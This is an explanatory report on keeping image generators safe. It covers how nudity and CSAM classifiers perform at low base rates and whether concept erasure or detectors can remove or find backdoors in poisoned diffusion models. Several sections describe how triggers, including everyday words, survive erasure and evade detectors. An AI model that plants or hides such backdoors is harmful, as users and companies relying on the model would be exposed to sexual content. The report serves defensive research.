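When π is very small, false alarms (the second term) make up most of the denominator unless f is very small too. Accuracy is also a poor measure when π is very small, because a filter that lets everything through would be 99.99% accurate on these 10 million pictures.

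The same calculation with rates from Giakoumoglou's study shows how far a test result can be from daily use:

| Classifier | Recall | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| OpenAI | 30.4% | 0.08% | 304 | 696 | about 7,600 | 3.8% |
| Rekognition | 70.7% | 5.4% | 707 | 293 | about 540,000 | 0.1% |

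OpenAI's classifier had a precision of 98.2% in the study, where about 12% of the pictures were sexual. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision here would be under 4%. These figures are rough. Its 0.08% false alarm rate is based on a single wrong flag, so the true rate could be several times higher. Rekognition's 5.4% rate was measured on a collection full of gore and other harmful scenes, and ordinary pictures of food and landscapes would probably cause fewer false alarms.

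How much the false alarms matter depends on what the service does with a flagged picture. If it withholds the picture and draws another, users in the invented example lose about one picture in a hundred, which many companies would accept. If people check the flags at ten seconds each, the 100,940 flags would take them about 280 hours, and one in every 106 pictures they looked at would be sexual. Suspending accounts automatically would be worse, because almost everyone suspended would be innocent.

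A company can therefore use a low threshold for blocking pictures and a high one for anything that affects the user. It can also send flagged pictures to a second classifier. If the second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 900 of the sexual pictures and 1,000 of the harmless ones would remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. Real classifiers are unlikely to be fully independent, since both may wrongly flag the same photo of a woman on a beach.

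Sexual images are rare across the service as a whole, but not among the outputs of a poisoned prompt. If "a photo of a cat" usually returns a nude, most flags on that prompt will be correct, so a cluster of flags on one innocent prompt can help reveal tampering.

### Child sexual abuse material

The main tool for detecting CSAM is hash matching. A service computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of a picture and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have already verified, without having to store those images. ROOST, which develops free safety software, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly created material can't match any existing hash.

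A hash list can stop an image from circulating again only after someone has found it once, which is a serious limit for image generators because they can produce a new picture every time. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, mentions a list of hashes for AI-generated CSAM that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains. NCMEC is the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports of such material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, reports that AI-generated images are still a small share of what it handles, but that their volume has grown very quickly since 2023 and they are often indistinguishable from photographs (IWF, 2026).

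A service needs a classifier for new images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* explains that the company has checked uploads with hash matching for known material and with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, for possible new material.

Because the law limits possession of child sexual abuse images, OpenAI built its own new classifier with help from NCMEC, which gave it controlled access to data from past cases. Rodriguez and colleagues note that developers who rely on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably have classifiers that perform quite differently. Outsiders usually can't check how well a classifier performs. According to Tech Policy Press, companies had to choose their thresholds with little idea of what they would miss, because miss rates weren't published.

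Age is also hard to classify. An investigator may be able to establish the real age of a person in a photograph, but a person in a generated picture has only an apparent age. Adults can look younger than 18 and teenagers can look older, so any classifier will make some mistakes near that boundary.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026, with results from both a prepared test set and real traffic. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card covers photographs and AI-generated images, and the classifier separately signals whether an image may be AI-generated.

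In the test on pictures that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The company also estimated that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If, to use invented numbers, the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. This would save a lot of reviewers' time and spare many innocent users suspicion, but it doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss. Because the test used uploads, it also doesn't show how well the classifier would work on the output of an image generator.

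Three companies tried the classifier before its release:

- fal's reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- invideo AI banned users in one in four of the cases it flagged.
- SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The three figures measure different things. fal's is precision for only the classifier's highest-confidence flags. SafetyKit's is recall for one kind of image. invideo AI's reflects the company's rules about bans as much as the classifier's accuracy. The 72% would also change on a service where such material was rarer or more common, for the same reason as in the calculation above. ROOST notes that the card includes a warning about this difference between a prepared test set and real traffic.

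The most worrying result is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images whose subjects were tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed abuse of Black children about two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and argue that it should now investigate the cause. They expect other classifiers to have similar biases, since researchers have found them in many kinds of content filter, but nobody can compare the products because the other developers don't publish such figures. They also object to using US racial categories, which don't measure how people look.

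The classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children. Uncertainty about age can't explain this, because toddlers don't look like adults. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video. The company offers the classifier free to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. It has also called for shared, independent tests of all such tools. ROOST has started a research project, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the tools' accuracy.

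## Does erasing sexual concepts from a model break the hidden link?

Erasing sexual concepts doesn't reliably break the hidden link. An image classifier can only block a sexual picture after the model has generated it, so developers also try to make models unable to generate one. They can filter sexual pictures out of the training data, or use concept erasure to change the weights of a finished model. Filtering can't remove anything an attacker adds later. Erasure can be done after the attack, but when researchers tried six erasure methods on poisoned models, none reliably removed the hidden link. Their test for nudity used prompts that were already sexual, so it is still unknown how often erasure would repair a model that returns a nude for "a photo of a cat".

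### Filtering the training data

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit pictures from their training set and trained a new model, which took about 150,000 hours of graphics processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with version 1.4 on I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The nudity detector NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 of version 1.4's pictures and 417 of version 2.0's.

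Filtering therefore seems to have removed about half of the nudity, although the two versions differ in more than their training data. One reason the other half remains, according to *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is that the filters missed some pornographic pictures.

Filtering didn't protect the Stable Diffusion v2 model that Wu and colleagues poisoned, because the attack supplied its own pictures of nudity.

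### How ESD erases a concept

Concept erasure takes much less computation than retraining. It also has an advantage over add-on filters because it changes the weights themselves. As *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out, anyone who has a model's code and weights can remove a filter. A company that downloads a checkpoint can run erasure on it without knowing whether it has a backdoor or what the trigger is.

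Gandikota's team developed one of the best-known methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs only the name of the unwanted concept, such as "nudity", and no pictures. It reverses a technique that most diffusion models use to follow prompts more closely. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty one. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's pull on the picture, and the generator multiplies it, typically by 7.5. ESD trains the model to move away from the concept instead:

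1. Make two copies of the model, freeze one and train the other.
2. Give the copy in training the prompt "nudity" and let it remove some of the noise, stopping at a random step.
3. Have the frozen copy predict the noise in this unfinished picture, once with the prompt "nudity" and once with an empty prompt.
4. Take the empty-prompt prediction and subtract the pull of "nudity" from it.
5. Adjust the weights of the copy in training so that its own prediction for "nudity" moves towards the result.

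*FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later study that uses ESD for comparison, gives a formula for the target in step 4. In simpler notation, it is:

$$\text{target} = n_0 - \eta\,(n_c - n_0)$$

Here n_c is the frozen copy's prediction for the concept, n_0 is its prediction for the empty prompt, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one value in the grid with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". The difference is 0.3, so the target is −0.1 when η is 1 and −0.7 when η is 3. Gandikota's team repeated the procedure for 1,000 updates.

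The result depends on which weights the training changes. Changing only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the denoiser, works well for an artist's style because the erasure applies mainly when the prompt names the artist. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed all the other layers of the denoiser so that the erasure would work even if the prompt didn't mention nudity. This version reduced I2P pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, and the FID on ordinary captions improved slightly, falling from 14.50 to 13.68.

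The team got messier results when it erased ten kinds of ordinary object, one at a time. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. When the team erased "church", the model sometimes left out only the crosses.

The version for nudity changes layers that contribute to the picture for any prompt, so it might work on a poisoned cat prompt. But its training uses only the prompt "nudity" and doesn't include a check of what the model draws for "cat".

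### Other erasure methods

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no gradual training. It replaces W*, the matrix of cross-attention weights that turns embeddings into keys and values, with a new matrix W that it calculates directly:

$$\min_W \sum \lVert W c_e - W^{*} c_a \rVert^2 + \sum \lVert W c_r - W^{*} c_r \rVert^2$$

Here c_e is the unwanted concept ("nudity") and c_a is a harmless replacement. Minimizing the left-hand sum makes the model respond to c_e as if the user had typed c_a. Minimizing the right-hand sum preserves the model's response to a list of other concepts, c_r.

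MACE is designed to erase many concepts at once. It removes traces of each concept from the other words in the prompt, then trains small add-on modules to suppress the concept where it would appear in the picture. Finally, it merges the modules into the model.

After erasing a concept, adversarially trained methods search for inputs that still bring it back, erase those too, and repeat. RECE adds this search to UCE, while Receler and AdvUnlearn build on ESD. Receler puts small modules into the denoiser. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, which its developers found to be the most robust place for erasure, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025).

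### Erasure after poisoning

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, tested these six methods on poisoned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their scenario, an attacker links a trigger to a concept that others are likely to erase and publishes the model. A well-meaning third party then runs erasure on it. They compared attackers with four kinds of access:

- **Data:** the attacker can only publish mislabelled pictures that end up in the training set.
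- **Text encoder:** the attacker can change the weights of the text encoder.
- **Cross-attention:** the attacker can change the cross-attention weights in the denoiser.
- **Whole denoiser:** the attacker can change weights throughout the denoiser.

For the nudity test, the team erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" together. They then gave each model the 931 I2P prompts in the "sexual" category, with the trigger added at the front, and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts. The "not poisoned" column shows the counts for models that went through erasure without any poisoning:

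| Erasure method | Not poisoned | Data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Whole denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 262 | 137 | 484 | 897 |
| ESD | 197 | 126 | 218 | 765 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 54 | 107 | 43 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 92 | 52 | 819 |
| Receler | 34 | 156 | 7 | 29 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 63 | 38 | 38 |
| Average | 72 | 156 | 104 | 235 | 503 |

With the strongest attack, the average rose about sevenfold, from 72 to 503. RECE had the largest relative increase, from 52 to 819. These are counts of body parts, and one picture can show several, so they don't give the number of nude pictures. The comparison also has no count for the model before erasure, so it doesn't show how much of the erasure each attack undid.

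Poisoning through data alone more than doubled the average count, to 156, but the effect varied widely between erasure methods. It raised the count for RECE from 52 to 333 and lowered it for ESD and AdvUnlearn. An attacker who can only publish pictures, and can't know which erasure method a company will use, therefore can't rely on the link surviving.

The problem also affects FLUX.1, a newer model, where the strongest attack raised the nudity count from 275 to 761 after ESD and from 245 to 702 after UCE. Even without poisoning, erasure left more nudity on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team calls the FLUX.1 results preliminary and tried only these two erasure methods on it, because methods for newer designs are less mature. MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn didn't work on Stable Diffusion 2.1 either, so a company with a poisoned copy of that version would have fewer erasure methods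 to choose from.

The main limitation for the cat case is that all 931 prompts were already in the sexual category. The test therefore shows that a trigger can bring back nudity that erasure was supposed to remove, but not that it can make an innocent prompt produce explicit images. The trigger was also a random string that nobody would type by accident.

The team's tests with celebrities and objects come closer, because the trigger replaced the target's name. The prompt was "an image of" followed by the trigger, with no other hint of what to draw. After erasure, the strongest attack still produced the right celebrity in 19% to 82% of pictures, depending on the erasure method. For objects such as birds and ships, the average was 71.6%, compared with 10% by chance for a classifier choosing among ten classes. If nudity behaves like these targets, a neutral prompt could also bring it back after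 erasure.

The trigger can look like normal text. In a comparison before erasure, a made-up person's name worked about as well as the random string. An everyday word like "cat" may be harder to use, because the model already strongly associates it with images of cats.

### Why another path can survive

A hidden link can lead to a sexual picture without relying on the word "nudity". But if an attacker changes the text encoder so that the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as "nudity", the rest of the model processes both in nearly the same way, so erasure in the denoiser blocks both. This is consistent with the fairly low counts for the text-encoder attack after most erasure methods. The exception in relative terms was AdvUnlearn, which works in the text encoder itself. With it, the count rose from 18 to 63.

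If the link is in the denoiser, the trigger can produce sexual images by a route separate from the word "nudity". UCE changes how the model handles "nudity" and deliberately leaves other inputs alone, so the trigger's route still works. After the cross-attention attack, the count was 484 for UCE and 52 for RECE, which makes the same kind of edit but also searches for other routes. RECE's search failed against the attack on the whole denoiser, probably because it covers only the cross-attention weights.

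The poisoned cat prompt is probably closer to the case with a separate route. Wu's team trained the model on captions about cats, so it could learn to connect "cat" with naked women without using the word "nudity".

UCE's formula suggests a further problem with everyday triggers. A company that downloads a poisoned model has no clean copy, so W* contains the poisoned weights. The right-hand sum is meant to keep the model's response to the listed concepts unchanged. For the nudity test, Braun and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary MSCOCO captions as this list. If such a list includes a caption with an everyday trigger, such as "cat", and the poisoned weights are in the cross-attention layers, UCE would help to preserve the backdoor. Braun and colleagues didn't test this, since their trigger was a random string that wouldn't appear in ordinary captions.

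Ordinary prompts can also bring back erased concepts in a model that nobody has poisoned. Li and colleagues give the example of prompts that name pornographic actors. The names have no sexual meaning by themselves, and their embeddings are far from those of words such as "naked", so erasing those words doesn't cover the names.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between avoiding a concept and destroying it. A model that avoids a concept no longer draws it when someone asks for it by name, but could still draw it if steered there by another route. They tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles, and used an automatic search for inputs that would bring the concept back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should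 still be able to draw:

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All six methods appear to work when tested with an ordinary prompt. After the search, models treated with UCE or the cross-attention version of ESD drew the concept in about two thirds of cases or more. STEREO (another adversarially trained method) and gradient ascent (which trains the model to make the concept less likely) suppressed the concept much better but did more damage to the model's other output.

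Lu's team also had the original model do the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, then passed the unfinished picture to a model with the concept erased. The model erased with UCE completed the picture as the erased concept 62.1% of the time. A backdoor might therefore only need to steer the early steps toward the concept, and the erased model could finish the picture. None of these tests covered nudity, which may be harder or easier to remove from a model than churches or Van Gogh's style.

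Randomness in image generation makes erasure harder to check. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe in one test may bring back the erased concept from a different random starting point. One harmless picture of a cat after erasure is therefore little evidence that the hidden link is gone.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

Receler and AdvUnlearn, the two adversarially trained methods that build on ESD, did best in Braun's nudity test. Under the strongest attack, the number of body parts counted across 931 sexual prompts was 131 for Receler and 38 for AdvUnlearn, compared with 820 for ESD itself. AdvUnlearn's count more than doubled but was still small.

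This result may overstate how well AdvUnlearn works. AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, so it can neutralise the sexual wording in the test prompts even if the trigger still works through the denoiser. When the trigger appeared alone, the strongest attack still succeeded after AdvUnlearn 57% of the time in the celebrity test and 62% in the object test. Those figures are much worse, and they are more relevant to innocent prompts. Receler did better, at 19% and 35%.

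Receler's protection also makes the model worse at drawing things it was not meant to erase. After Receler erased one celebrity from an unpoisoned model, a classifier recognised only 67.4% of pictures of other celebrities, down from 91.6%. RECE caused a similar loss. AdvUnlearn caused none on this measure, but it does damage that standard measures miss. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used TIFA, a test of whether a picture contains the objects, colours, numbers and relationships in the prompt. AdvUnlearn scored 63.1, against 76.3 for the original model.

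FID and the usual score for prompt matching can miss such errors, because a picture of two vases can look as realistic as a picture of three. Yousaf's team found that safety training often pushes the embeddings of different prompts closer together, making similar requests harder for the model to distinguish. Their own method counters this. It scored 75.4 and cut the average success rate of attacks from 67.6% to 1.2%, so the loss of detail isn't inevitable. But this method, too, changes only the text encoder, so a hidden link in the denoiser might survive it.

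The search also takes time. AdvUnlearn needs about 30 hours for 1,000 training steps, or seven hours in the faster version that Braun's team used, while UCE makes its edit in a single step.

### Suppression that ignores the text

SafeGen, the method from Li and colleagues, changes the denoiser's self-attention layers. These layers relate each part of the picture to every other part and don't use the prompt directly, so the method doesn't depend on words. The team trained them with an empty prompt on 100 sets of three pictures: a nude, the same nude covered by a mosaic, and an ordinary photo of people. The model learned to turn nudity into a mosaic and leave the ordinary photos alone.

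On the sexual prompts from I2P, SafeGen removed 92.7% of the exposed body parts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated. The figure was 63.9% for ESD and 47.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which relies on filtered training data. On 56,000 AI-written captions of real pornographic pictures, SafeGen reduced the number of exposed body parts from 4,533 to 27. The comparison with ESD may be unfair, because Li and colleagues describe ESD as a change to the cross-attention layers, and its developers recommend that version for removing art styles, not nudity.

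The quality of harmless pictures barely dropped, with an FID of 20.31 compared with 20.05 for the original model. *ForceForget* (2026) also found that SafeGen kept the FID close to the original, but notes that SafeGen needs the extra photos of people to do so.

In an outside test, Qi and colleagues found that SafeGen removed between 58.6% and 92.3% of nudity, depending on the set of hostile prompts. SafeGen therefore probably suppresses nudity better than erasure by name does, but by a smaller margin than its developers' results suggest.

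In principle, this approach should handle a poisoned cat prompt better than any of the six methods in Braun's study. The layers respond to the picture as it forms, so it shouldn't matter whether the prompt contains "nude" or "cat". However, SafeGen's developers designed it for hostile prompts, and Braun and colleagues left tests of such methods on backdoored models for future work. They caution that these methods, too, may block only the routes to nudity that came up in training.

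The order of events would also matter. If a company ran SafeGen before an attacker fine-tuned the model, the fine-tuning could undo the change, just as it can bring nudity back to a model trained on filtered data. If the company downloaded an already poisoned checkpoint, ran SafeGen on it, and it worked, someone who asked for a cat would get a mosaic instead of a nude. The mosaic would still be the wrong picture, but it would give the company a reason to inspect the model.

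## Can a poisoned model be detected?

Researchers can detect many poisoned models, but mostly those with unusual triggers. In their developers' own tests, the best detectors are over 95% accurate at telling ordinary prompts from prompts that contain an odd character, a rare token or a fixed phrase. Several detectors fail when the trigger is a common word, the kind that an innocent prompt such as "a photo of a cat" would contain. Models poisoned to produce sexual images may be easier to detect by counting how often an image classifier flags the results of each prompt, but none of the detection studies has tried this.

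In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li and colleagues sort defences by when they act: during training, on the finished model, or on each prompt.

### During training

A developer can filter the training data, or change the training method so the model is less likely to learn a false link. A company that downloads a finished checkpoint can do neither, because it has no access to the training.

Poisoned examples can be hard to filter out even with access to the training data. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) describes poisoned examples that differ from clean ones only by a common word in the caption and a small edit to the picture. These would be much harder to find than a picture of a naked woman with a caption about a cat.

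### On the finished model

Some detectors examine a model before anyone uses it. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) checks LoRAs, small files of weight changes that people download and add to a base model. The method relies on the trigger appearing repeatedly in the poisoned captions. Each repetition pushes the weights in a similar direction, so the finished LoRA should react more strongly to the trigger than to unrelated words.

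TokenScanner puts every token in the model's vocabulary into four simple templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. For add-ons that change the denoiser, it gives each token w this score:

$$S(w) = \mathrm{median}\big(\lVert \Delta W_K h(w) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta W_V h(w) \rVert\big)$$

Here h(w) is the token's embedding, and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the add-on's changes to the weights that turn embeddings into keys and values. The median covers all templates and cross-attention layers. For add-ons that change the text encoder, the score is how far the token's embedding has moved.

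For changes to the denoiser, the scanner then divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the top 20. If all 20 scores were equal, the result would be 0.25. If the top five were 10 each and the other 15 were 1 each, the result would be 0.77 (50/65), which suggests that the add-on reacts unusually strongly to a few tokens. The scanner flags an add-on if its result is higher than the results for about 90% of a reference set of harmless add-ons.

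Liu and Zhang tested 840 poisoned add-ons and 840 popular harmless ones. The scanner caught 96.55% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the harmless ones. For 99.40% of the poisoned add-ons, the top five tokens included part or all of the trigger. A scan took 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, not counting the time to load the model.

A false alarm rate of 11% would be a problem for a hub. If one add-on in 1,000 were poisoned (an invented figure), a scan of 100,000 would flag about 97 poisoned add-ons and 10,900 harmless ones. But the scan also lists suspicious tokens, so the hub could generate a few pictures from each and run a nudity classifier on them. This step should work well for sexual pictures, because the hub would know what to look for.

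Wu and colleagues poisoned a whole model instead of an add-on. An adapted version of TokenScanner handles whole models by subtracting the weights of the clean base model from those of the suspect one. This works only if the defender has the right base model. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights. Braun and colleagues also note the need for a clean reference. They found that direct edits to the cross-attention weights left strong traces, while more gradual changes to the text encoder or the whole denoiser were harder to detect.

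A backdoor that responds to a broad idea could also be harder to detect because it spreads the signal across too many tokens. When Liu and Zhang tried newer image models, one trigger raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens. Detection got worse until they increased the number of top tokens in the calculation from 5 to 1,000. A backdoor for "cat" might similarly affect "kitten" and many other related words.

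Other warning signs include a raised FID, spillover to other prompts and, for tampered code, sudden jumps between the model's layers. Poor results from concept erasure might be another. After Braun and colleagues used ESD to erase celebrities from a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1, prompts with a celebrity's name still produced that person 13.4% of the time. The rate was 56.0% for copies with a poisoned text encoder. But this sign is unreliable, because the rate was 7.7%, lower than for the clean copy, when the attack had changed the whole denoiser.

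### On each prompt

Most detectors run while the model is in use and score one prompt at a time. Researchers usually summarise the results with the AUC, which here is the chance that a random poisoned prompt scores higher than a random clean one.

Suppose three poisoned prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The poisoned prompt has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 89%. A company would still have to choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.75 would catch two of the poisoned prompts with no false alarms, while 0.5 would catch all three but wrongly flag one clean prompt.

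**T2IShield** (2024) uses the model's attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. Different words normally have different maps, but in many poisoned models the trigger dominates the prompt and the maps become alike. T2IShield averages the maps over 50 denoising steps, then applies two tests. One measures how similar the maps are in overall structure, and the other uses covariance, a measure of how values vary together, to find subtler patterns.

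Braun and colleagues tested T2IShield on their strongest attack, which changes weights throughout the denoiser, and it separated poisoned from clean prompts with an AUC near 90%. This is encouraging, because none of the six erasure methods had fully removed the same attack. But the test used celebrities as the hidden content and a random string as the trigger, so it doesn't show how well T2IShield would detect an ordinary prompt that returns nudity.

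**UFID** needs only the pictures a model produces. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), it generates several variations and measures how similar they are to each other. If small changes to the prompt make almost no difference to the picture, something may be overriding the prompt. This works well when a backdoor always returns the same picture, but less well when it returns varied pictures of the same kind, so a model that produces many different nudes for the prompt "cat" could escape detection.

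**NaviT2I** hides the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much the activity inside the network changes early in denoising. Hiding a trigger should cause a larger change than its ordinary meaning explains. But in "a photo of a cat", "cat" should control nearly everything in the picture even if the model is clean, so a large change would be hard to interpret.

**BlackMirror** looks for a mismatch between the prompt and the picture. One AI model lists the objects in the prompt, and another lists the objects in the picture. Anything missing or unexpected is suspicious. The system then removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates more pictures and checks whether the mismatch remains. For an unexpected object o, the score is the average over N pictures:

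$$s(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(o)$$

where p_i(o) is the probability, according to the second model, that picture i contains the object. The researchers chose five pictures as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

In tests on eight backdoors, *BlackMirror* reports an average F1 of 89.46, compared with 72.29 for UFID. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. Image models often add or omit things by accident, so without the repeated pictures the system wrongly flagged 93% of clean prompts. Using repeated pictures reduced that rate to 15%.

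This is still too high for a live service to block every flagged prompt, but the approach suits the poisoned cat prompt, which repeatedly produces a picture of a naked woman instead of a cat. The prompt names only one object, so the system has nothing harmless to remove, but it could still generate more pictures from the same words.

**SET**, the method in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, deliberately disturbs the model. It multiplies the attention scores by a number λ:

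$$R_\lambda = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

When λ is 1, the model works normally. SET tries five values of λ between 0.2 and 20 and records how much the output of the attention layers changes over the first five denoising steps. It learns the usual pattern of changes from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose changes fall too far outside that pattern.

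Li and colleagues support this with a proof that clean and poisoned prompts can respond differently to scaling. However, the proof covers only values of λ very close to 1, so only the experiments support the values they used. Across five attacks, SET's average AUC was 95.1%, compared with 86.0% for the best earlier method. Its average accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 78.3%.

A high AUC didn't always mean accurate decisions. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, SET had an AUC of 92.9% but an accuracy of only 64.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. It usually gave poisoned prompts higher scores than clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place for this attack.

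**NDDL** also learns what normal generation looks like. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, follow the attention maps, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise from one denoising step to the next. They train a small model on clean prompts to predict the next step, and measure its error:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1} - \hat{r}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

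Here r is a list of d numbers that summarises the state of the generation, and r̂ is the prediction. Large errors over a few steps in a row suggest a backdoor. Accuracy was 99.0% with all three kinds of information, but between 58.7% and 63.5% with any one alone.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL's accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99.0% across five attacks, compared with 89.3% to 99.3% for the best earlier method. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL's accuracy was 91.2%, NaviT2I's was 83.8% and UFID's was 42.2%, but this test covered only one attack. The triggers were odd characters and fixed phrases.

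### Do the results hold up in other studies?

The same detector can perform very differently from one study to another. The next table shows detection AUCs for EvilEdit, an attack that edits cross-attention weights. In the SET and NDDL studies, the trigger was an ordinary adjective followed by "cat".

| Detector | SET study | TokenScanner study | NDDL study |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 49.0% | not tested | 62.2% |
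| T2IShield | 36.3% and 45.0% (two tests) | not tested | 85.8% |
| NaviT2I | 70.8% | 73.4% | 95.5% |
| SET | 83.4% | 64.1% | not tested |
| TokenScanner, adapted to prompts | not tested | 99.9% | not tested |
| NDDL | not tested | not tested | 98.6% |

In every column, the detector that the study introduced scored highest, possibly because the researchers tuned their own method more carefully. NDDL's 98.6% can't be compared directly with SET's 83.4%, because the studies used different prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion. The older detectors also did much better in the NDDL study, so its test may have been easier. A company should expect lower accuracy than the developers report, and test a detector on its own model before relying on it.

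### When the trigger is an everyday prompt

A few tests come close to the cat case. One of the seven attack settings used to test TokenScanner had common keywords as triggers. Liu and Zhang tested NaviT2I on prompts that contained the trigger, and it still detected only 2 of the 120 poisoned add-ons. TokenScanner detected 115 of them without being given the triggers.

In a larger test of the same attack, with 500 triggered prompts, NaviT2I caught 4.2% and SET caught 33.6%. The version of TokenScanner adapted to judge prompts caught all 500 and wrongly flagged 1% of clean prompts. These are the most relevant results so far. They suggest that comparing the model's weights with those of a clean base model finds everyday triggers better than watching for unusual behaviour, but no other team has confirmed the results yet.

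One of the triggers in *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) was "latte coffee", a phrase many people might type. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time with T2IShield in place, but UFID stopped it completely, probably because this kind of attack replaces the whole picture. The attack triggered by "beautiful car" changes only part of the picture, and it still succeeded in a third or more of attempts with UFID in place.

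Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that existing detectors caught only 2% to 25.8% of prompts when the trigger was a meaning instead of a fixed wording. *Token by Token, Compromised*, which covers a different type of image generator, found that prompt-scanning security tools flagged none of the common words it used as triggers.

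None of these studies reports a result for an ordinary request that returns sexual pictures. Detectors such as SET and NDDL may also struggle with this attack, because they learn normal behaviour by running clean prompts through the suspect model. The defender doesn't know that "cat" is the trigger, so the supposedly clean prompts may include some about cats. The detector would then learn the poisoned response as normal. SET ignores a small share of outliers, which may help if only a few of the reference prompts are affected.

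A defence can also try to avoid the trigger without finding it. PEPPER has a language model rewrite each prompt in different words that describe a similar picture. Simple synonyms often aren't enough. After one attack on "beautiful cat", a prompt for a "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat) still returned the attacker's zebra. PEPPER chooses words that are further away in meaning, such as "beige beverage" for a latte, and adds small details, because many backdoors weaken in long prompts. In most of the tests by Chew and colleagues, this cut the attack's success rate to almost zero, but the rate for "latte coffee" was still 73% to 81%, depending on the judge.

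In the same study, most attacks worked nearly every time with short prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger, but one of them stopped working altogether with long captions. A model tested only with detailed captions could therefore pass and still return the wrong picture to someone who types a few words.

### Does later fine-tuning remove the link?

Companies often fine-tune the models they download, which might accidentally weaken a backdoor. Wu and colleagues tested this with a model that returned the Happy Merchant meme for "a photo of a cat". They fine-tuned it on ten pictures resembling Lightning McQueen, the car from the film *Cars*, with a caption about a cartoon automobile. The model learned to draw the car, but its cat pictures were still over 75% similar to the meme.

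The score had probably fallen a little, since similar models scored around 80% without this step. But the experiment was small, and training on pictures of cars should have little effect on what the model draws for "cat". *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) followed a different backdoor through longer fine-tuning and found that it weakened gradually. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore not a dependable repair, and nobody has measured how it affects a backdoor that produces sexual pictures.

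Fine-tuning on the affected prompt makes more sense. Wu and colleagues recommend that once user complaints identify a prompt, the company should train the model on that prompt with correct pictures, but they didn't report testing this repair. A company that knows its model is poisoned might do better to replace it, because it could have other triggers that nobody has complained about.

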